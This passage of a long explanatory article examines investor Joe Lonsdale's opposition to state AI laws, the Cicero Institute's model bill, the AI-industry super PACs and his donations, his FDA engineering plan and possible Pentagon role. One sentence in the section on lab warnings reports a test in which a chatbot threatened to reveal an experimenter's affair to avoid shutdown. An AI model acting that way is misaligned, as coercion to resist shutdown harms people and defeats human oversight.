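Lonsdale wrote both articles before the two governors signed these laws, so he was not arguing against them directly. Colorado's original act fits his complaint better because it covered both companies that built AI and those that used it in decisions such as hiring and lending.

Lonsdale did anticipate exemptions. In the Fox News piece, he says that even if a bill exempts some start-ups, "compliance drag" still protects the giants, but he doesn't explain how. A growing company might lose its exemption just as it became a serious competitor, or pay indirectly through higher prices for the models it uses. But with a threshold of $500 million in revenue, a company would keep its exemption until late in its growth. The Cicero Institute also advises states to exempt AI start-ups from existing regulations, which makes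 little sense unless exemptions help them.

Lonsdale argues against regulators by citing Friedrich Hayek, the economist who held that no central authority can gather all the knowledge needed to run a complex system. But Hayek's argument also supports letting states try different rules and see which work, as Sanders and Schneier recommend. Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, adds that Congress has failed to pass a general privacy law since the internet began. If Congress is as slow on AI, preemption could leave the country with very few AI rules.

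### Punishing harm under existing law

Lonsdale opposes fifty states regulating "the math behind AI" and would rather update ordinary criminal and civil law. He points out that fraud, defamation and revenge porn are already illegal, and that a state can add AI-made sexual images to its criminal code without creating a new agency. He also cites Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which lets artists sue over AI copies of their voices, as a law that the 2025 ban would not have affected. He calls such laws "outcome based" because they apply when someone does something harmful.

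The Cicero Institute's *Guiding Principles for State AI Policy* turns this view into advice for state legislators. It advises them to use AI in government, cut outdated rules, and rely on courts and existing statutes when AI injures someone. It also advises them to write the law themselves instead of handing power to regulators, whom established firms may capture. Its examples of bad policy include licences for basic uses of AI, extensive testing before release, and new oversight agencies.

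In February 2025 the institute followed this with a model bill, the AI Innovation and Child Protection Act, which Jones and Meier (2025) set out in *Rejecting AI Planning*. Under the bill, a state agency could write a rule specifically about AI only if the legislature had told it to address a particular harm. The rule would have to be the least restrictive way to do so, with benefits that clearly outweighed its effects on innovation and competition, and it could not favour established firms. Agencies could not require a review of a model's code or training data before release. Emergency rules would lapse unless legislators ratified them at their next session.

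The bill also makes it a crime to distribute AI-made sexual images of someone without their consent, and it closes a possible loophole for AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Lonsdale's approach works well here because these are clear harms with identifiable culprits.

The clause on self-harm is much weaker. It creates a felony of developing or distributing an AI application "specifically designed to promote self-harm", but hardly anyone tries to build one. The bill exempts developers whose product generates such material solely because of what a user typed, if they did not intend it. A company whose general-purpose chatbot encouraged a suicidal teenager would probably escape prosecution under this clause, however poorly it had tested the product. The family could still sue, since the bill leaves existing civil law in place.

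But a lawsuit comes only after an injury, and only if somebody knows about it. A job applicant turned down by a biased program may never find out why. And if an AI system helped someone start an epidemic, no company could pay for the damage. The audits and incident reports in the FRONTIER Act are meant to reveal such dangers earlier, which a criminal code cannot easily do.

### AI in ordinary industries

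Much of Lonsdale's urgency comes from what he expects AI to do for the economy. In his 2025 essay, he writes that AI will make the country much wealthier "when we apply it to industry", and that its promise has little to do with college essays or generated images. He hopes for cures, personalised education and higher productivity. He told Bair that American power generation and industrial output had stalled for decades and were now growing again thanks to AI. He also said that prices, including for healthcare, should fall a lot in the 2030s. 8VC has built its latest fund around the same idea.

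He does accept some limits on building data centres for AI. He told Bair that they should supply their own energy and stand far enough from homes that noise is not a daily problem. He dismissed worries about their water use as "a fake issue" and said golf courses probably use more. He also blamed hostility to data centres on Chinese spending on TikTok, but gave no evidence for this in the interview.

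Even if he is right about the benefits, they don't show that the rules do more harm than good. Sanders and Schneier compare AI with medicine, where safety rules have pushed companies towards drugs that are safe and effective without stopping them from inventing new ones. Lonsdale could fairly answer that drug approval is slow and expensive, and that he wants to spare AI this kind of advance permission. However, SB 53 requires no such permission and does not regulate how a factory or hospital uses AI. It could hold ordinary industries back only by delaying the underlying models or making them more expensive to use.

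Lonsdale cites Europe as a warning against heavier regulation, saying its rules have "all but killed the sector" there. Jones and Meier put Europe's share of venture funding for AI below 10%, against 60–70% for the United States, and largely blame strict regulation. The European Union's AI Act cannot have caused this gap, because its first obligations took effect only in February 2025, the month their paper came out. Older European rules and smaller pools of capital may have contributed.

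### Warnings from the leading labs

In Austin, Lonsdale said that some leading companies' warnings of existential risk from AI amounted to a dangerous attempt to shape public policy (Brock, 2026, *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy*). Existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. He criticised people at OpenAI and close to Anthropic for funding outside groups that want stronger regulation. Public First, a political network partly funded by Anthropic, backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Lonsdale called what the two companies were pushing "very dangerous" and said it could produce "an oligopoly" with control over government policy.

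He is nonetheless a small investor in Anthropic. He had told CNBC in June that he had bought into the company and that it "clearly has the momentum". In Austin he called it "the highest-performing company in the world over the last few years" and praised its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The stake makes his criticism a little more credible, since rules that protected Anthropic from competition would presumably help his investment. But 8VC mainly funds younger companies, which would lose from such rules.

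Reason made a similar case against Amodei in 2025, after he argued in The New York Times against the ten-year ban. Amodei wanted the White House and Congress to agree on a transparency standard for AI companies, with state laws filling the gap until they did. Reason argued that this would shield Anthropic from competitors. But Matthew Mittelsteadt, the Cato Institute researcher the magazine quoted against Amodei, also thought national transparency rules were "absolutely the way to go". Supporters of regulation also worry about regulatory capture. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) argues that the government should regulate AI but not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

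Suspicion about motives is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false. A company that sells fire doors gains from a stricter fire code, but fires are still a real danger. To judge whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, people have to look at what the systems can do. Lonsdale's remarks in Austin were mainly about who would gain, but Mittelsteadt did address some of the evidence about the systems. Amodei had described a test in which a chatbot threatened to reveal an experimenter's affair to avoid being shut down, and Mittelsteadt called the set-up "very contrived".

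In the same month, Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, called on the leading companies to slow the development of their most advanced models. They said that increasingly powerful systems could threaten humanity if safeguards failed to keep up. A slowdown would be an expensive lobbying tactic because it would delay products these companies hope to sell, but it might also suit them if it preserved their lead. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence either way. However, regulatory capture does not explain similar warnings from academic researchers with no stake in these companies.

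The details of a rule are a better guide to whether it protects the leading companies. If every developer needed a licence, small competitors would suffer, and Lonsdale would have a strong case. It is much harder to argue that a law favours Anthropic and OpenAI when it puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If safety is "a real thing", the narrow criminal laws he prefers would do little about the dangers the three executives described.

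### Government and military AI

Lonsdale is more willing to accept oversight of the government's own use of AI. He told Bair that he found the Chinese Communist Party's use of AI to track its people "terrifying", and that Americans should demand transparency and audits that their own government cannot escape. The state can put people in prison, which is a good reason to hold it to a higher standard than a software company. Such audits would presumably cover some of the government work done with Palantir's software.

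He takes a related view of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a person directing each step. In Austin he called AI-powered versions the future of warfare and said that accountability must remain with military leaders. "There's always a person responsible," he said, meaning the person in charge who had studied and approved the system. Under that standard, an officer who approved a drone's software months earlier could count as responsible for a strike that nobody reviewed. A stricter rule would require a person to approve each attack.

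A strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, early in 2026 killed more than 175 children and teachers, according to Iranian officials. Brock writes that a preliminary US investigation found American forces were likely responsible and pointed to outdated intelligence. Responsibility in such a case can be hard to assign, because the blame may fall partly on whoever failed to update the records and partly on the officers who relied on them. Lonsdale said it was easy for outsiders to judge when they were not there in "the fog of war".

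He also has money at stake, since he and 8VC have backed several defence companies, including Anduril. He told the Austin audience that many of his companies were likely to buy Ukrainian defence firms, whose drones have improved quickly during the war with Russia. A rule that holds commanders responsible may leave manufacturers with less responsibility. Lonsdale has been mentioned for a senior post at the Pentagon, which buys these weapons. When Reuters asked whether he would serve, he said that anyone should consider a request from a president, but that he was focused on his businesses and his community.

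## His political donations and the AI super PACs

Lonsdale also gives money to the politicians who will decide these questions. Most of it goes to Republicans, though some of his earlier gifts went to Democrats. How much he can give depends heavily on who receives it.

In the 2026 elections, one person could give a candidate for Congress $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Super PACs, by contrast, are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. They buy their own advertisements for or against candidates and report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

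### America PAC and the Republican committees

In 2024 Lonsdale gave $1 million to America PAC, the super PAC that his friend Elon Musk set up to help elect Donald Trump. The New York Times counted Lonsdale among the PAC's leaders and reported that he was also a major fundraiser. Several other technology investors joined him and Musk.

America PAC worked mainly to turn out Trump's supporters in swing states. It spent its money on canvassing, digital advertising and direct mail, and had bought no television time by mid-October. Early on, it fired several contractors and paused its advertising. Morris (2024) reports in *Elon Musk dropped $75 million to elect Trump* that Musk then gave $75 million in three months and was the only donor that quarter. Lonsdale gave little by comparison, so he probably mattered more as an early recruiter of donors.

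His giving for the 2026 elections is harder to add up. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the publication Citation Needed, lists $883,500 in contributions under his firm, 8VC, going back to August 2024. About $476,000 of that appears under Lonsdale's name and about $87,000 under three colleagues, Andrew Oetting, Jake Medwell and Alexander Moore. The remaining $320,000 or so, including $150,000 to a fund for Senate Republicans, is not listed under any individual's name.

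The list probably also counts some money twice. A joint fundraising committee takes one large cheque and divides it among several campaigns or party committees. On 24 April 2025, Lonsdale gave $50,000 to Grow the Majority, a joint committee led by the House speaker, Mike Johnson. On the same day, the House Republicans' campaign committee recorded $38,000 from him. If that $38,000 was the committee's share of the $50,000, he gave $50,000 that day, not $88,000.

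At least three other joint gifts have same-day matches of this kind. Without the likely duplicates, the gifts under his own name total roughly $395,000. The total would be nearly $800,000 if every unnamed gift was also his and none of the matches were duplicates, but the lower end of that range seems more likely.

Most of this money went to the Republican Party, including $125,000 to the Republican National Committee and at least $77,000 to the Senate Republicans' campaign committee. He also gave smaller sums to individual members of Congress. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, who wants to override state AI laws, received $5,000, as did Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee that drafts the Pentagon's budget. These are ordinary gifts for a rich donor with business in Washington, and they are too small to buy much influence on their own. The few Democrats on the list, such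 as Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, got their money from Oetting or from someone not named on the list.

### Leading the Future

Lonsdale's best-known political gift of the 2026 cycle went to Leading the Future, a network campaigning for light AI rules set only by the federal government. It launched in August 2025 with a promise to spend $100 million. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) lists Lonsdale as a supporter, alongside the investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity.

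The network copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry, and shares a strategist with it. Fairshake built a very large fund, then spent it in 2024 helping friendly candidates in both parties and attacking critics. It helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a Democrat sceptical of cryptocurrency. A fund like this can also influence politicians it doesn't spend money on, because they know what happened to Brown.

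Leading the Future collects most of the money and passes it to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. This split presumably makes the support easier to accept, since a Republican in a primary would rather not take help from a group that also helps Democrats. In October 2026, a third offshoot, Building the Future, started running advertisements for candidates who favour data centres.

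The network also has a non-profit arm, Build American AI, which runs "issue ads". These may name a candidate and comment on their record on AI. As long as the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the non-profit need only tell the tax authorities each year how much it raised and does not have to name its donors, according to the news site NOTUS.

### How much Lonsdale gave

Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025 and named Lonsdale among its main donors. The public filings for that year show one gift from him, of $250,000 (0.2% of the $125 million), from his company Lonsdale Enterprises to American Mission. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Brockman and Brockman's wife, Anna, and nothing from Lonsdale.

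He does not seem to have given more since. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave another $12.5 million in February 2026, but Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a running account of the network's money, still lists only $250,000 in outside income for American Mission for the whole cycle. American Mission spent $16.3 million, almost all of which must have come from the lead committee.

A larger gift from Lonsdale could be hidden in the network's non-profit arm, Build American AI. The three super PACs reported only about $51 million in donations for 2025, $74 million less than the network's claimed total. Some of the difference may have been pledges, such as the $25 million that arrived from Andreessen and Horowitz in February. The rest, perhaps $49 million, could have gone to Build American AI, but there is no public evidence that Lonsdale is one of its donors.

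Press reports that list him alongside Brockman and Andreessen therefore make him look more important to the network than his known donations do. His association with Leading the Future may have helped it more than his money did, since he is well connected among Republicans and had already helped Musk raise money for Trump.

### The Gober and Bores races

The network started by supporting one candidate and opposing another. In Texas it backed Chris Gober, a lawyer for Musk who was running for the seat of Michael McCaul, a retiring Republican. McCaul had supported limits on exports of AI chips to China. Gober promised to protect American inventions from Chinese spying and to support "smart investments in American AI infrastructure".

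Gober won his primary. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reports that by early July, 25 of the 28 candidates the network backed had won their primaries and two had yet to face voters. The only one to lose was Jesse Jackson Jr., a Democrat in Illinois. The network spent less than about $986,000 on Gober's race, since he is not among the eight candidates on whom it spent the most. The 8VC list also includes $3,500 for his campaign and $3,500 for a fund connected to it, but does not show which partner gave the money.

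The other target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Bores had helped write the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI. Before signing it, the governor pressed legislators to weaken its reporting rules and reduce its penalties. Leading the Future supported the weakened version and opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger one.

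Think Big spent $8.2 million against Bores, more than a fifth of its network's spending in the cycle. Groups on the other side of the AI debate spent more to help him. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Democrat.

It is hard to tell how much the advertising mattered. Bores had several opponents, and his side outspent the network attacking him. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* found that no candidate had clearly won or lost on AI alone. Leading the Future's candidates had a high success rate, but that doesn't prove much either, because a group can raise its rate by backing likely winners.

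Lonsdale gave his disclosed money to American Mission, the Republican arm, so it did not pay for the campaign against Bores. American Mission's largest known effort was for Darline Graham, a Senate candidate in South Carolina. It and Building the Future spent $5.2 million supporting her.

After the primaries the network became much more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and that most of what Leading the Future spent that autumn went to safe seats. Campaign finance observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Support from an AI industry group might well lose votes for a candidate in a close race.

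### The complaint about hidden payees

Super PACs must report whom they pay as well as who pays them. On 5 May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a non-profit that works for stricter campaign finance rules, filed a complaint with the FEC against American Mission and Think Big. The complaint alleged that each had sent nearly all its spending through a single company, set up shortly after the super PAC itself, according to the center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026).

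If a super PAC pays $1 million to a polling firm, an advertising agency and a consultant, the public can normally see all three payments. If it pays the whole sum to one company, which then pays the other three, its report shows only that company. This can be legal when the company is a real contractor that hires help. The Campaign Legal Center says that neither company in its complaint appears to be a real contractor, and that both exist to hide where the money goes. If it is right, Lonsdale's $250,000 went to a committee that broke the law, though nothing in the complaint suggests that he knew how the committee paid its bills.

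The complaint includes "the leaders of OpenAI and Palantir" among the network's donors. The Palantir reference is presumably to Lonsdale, who left the company in 2009.

### Public First and Anthropic's money

Public First, the rival network, began a few months after Leading the Future and also backs candidates in both parties. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs its non-profit arm, Public First Action. The group has one super PAC that supports Democrats, one that supports Republicans and one that works with both. It had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026 and spent about $20 million.

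Anthropic gave the non-profit Public First Action $20 million on the condition that it use the money to educate the public about AI policy and not on elections. The condition may make less difference than it seems to, because if a group already planned to spend $20 million on education, the gift frees the same amount of its other money for campaigns. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to the super PAC that spent heavily on Bores. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also gave $1 million of his own money to a Public First super PAC, without that condition.

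The two networks disagree less than their spending suggests. Both accept some safeguards and want to protect children online. Carson told CNBC that if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law, overriding state rules would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". He mainly objects to blocking state rules while Congress does nothing. Leading the Future says it does not oppose state laws and cites its support for the final RAISE Act.

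Lonsdale funds Leading the Future but also owns a small stake in Anthropic, which funds that super PAC's opponent. These positions are consistent, because an investor can admire a company's products and dislike its politics.

His complaint that people at OpenAI fund groups seeking stronger regulation is less consistent with the donations. Some OpenAI employees have given to Public First, but Axios put the combined gifts of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI staff to its super PAC at just over $2 million. The largest known political donation from anyone senior at OpenAI, the Brockmans' $25 million, went to Leading the Future, which is on the side Lonsdale supports.

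A voter who heard only Lonsdale's remarks in Austin would not guess that he and Brockman, OpenAI's president, were paying for the same campaign. Lonsdale could answer that Brockman's gifts are personal and that OpenAI's own lobbying worries him more.

### His standing in Washington

Lonsdale has also tried to change federal agencies from the inside. In July 2025 he announced a plan to place 15 to 20 software engineers, data scientists and product managers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines can go on sale. He wrote in *Engineering Faster Cures at the FDA* that the Abundance Institute, a non-profit linked to the billionaire Charles Koch, was raising $4 million for the project and that he would sponsor one engineer himself.

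The engineers would have stayed on the institute's payroll while working beside the FDA's reviewers, under a law that lets outside employees serve temporarily in government. Lonsdale wanted them to connect old databases, automate paperwork and build an AI tool to flag anomalies, so reviewers would not have to read every page. He argued that China was approving gene and cell therapies twice as fast as the FDA.

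The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, later said the claim was "not true", Politico reported. An FDA spokesperson gave a narrower answer in NOTUS's *'They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software'*, saying the agency had "no existing engagements" with the institute. Lonsdale's post described the pilot's tasks in the present tense and thanked the health secretary and the FDA's commissioner for their leadership, so a reader could easily think the agency had agreed, though the post did not mention a signed agreement.

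The plan also raised a conflict of interest. 8VC has invested in dozens of biotech companies, and Moore (2025) found in *Billionaire Pharma Investors Fund Privatized 'Strike Team' at the FDA* that many of them have business before the FDA. Faster reviews would help those companies even without favouritism. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, told NOTUS that AI could usefully take over tedious work at the agency, but feared that Lonsdale's team would be "like a Trojan horse" that damaged the civil service. One current reviewer dismissed the announcement as "for the investors, not for us".

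A Pentagon job would give Lonsdale far more direct power. In the summer of 2026 the White House reviewed possible replacements for Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, and asked senior senators whether its choices could win confirmation. Stone, Banco and Jeans reported in *Exclusive-White House reviews candidates to replace Hegseth deputy Feinberg, sources say* (2026) that nobody had yet decided to remove Feinberg. Three weeks later, Brock wrote that people had mentioned Lonsdale for a senior Pentagon role, but did not say which role or connect him to the search for Feinberg's successor.

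Any such post would force him to deal with his investments in Anduril, Epirus and other military suppliers, probably by selling them or staying out of decisions that affected them. He would also need the Senate's approval. He has given money to several Republican senators, including Tim Sheehy of Montana and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, though he did so before the reports appeared.

Lonsdale defended the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, on X. Critics had attacked Hegseth in December 2025 for boasting about deadly strikes on alleged drug boats. In the same exchange, Lonsdale wrote that if he were in charge, the country would "quickly try and hang men after three violent crimes", in public, to deter others (Bedigan, 2025, *Billionaire Palantir co-founder calls for return of public hangings*).
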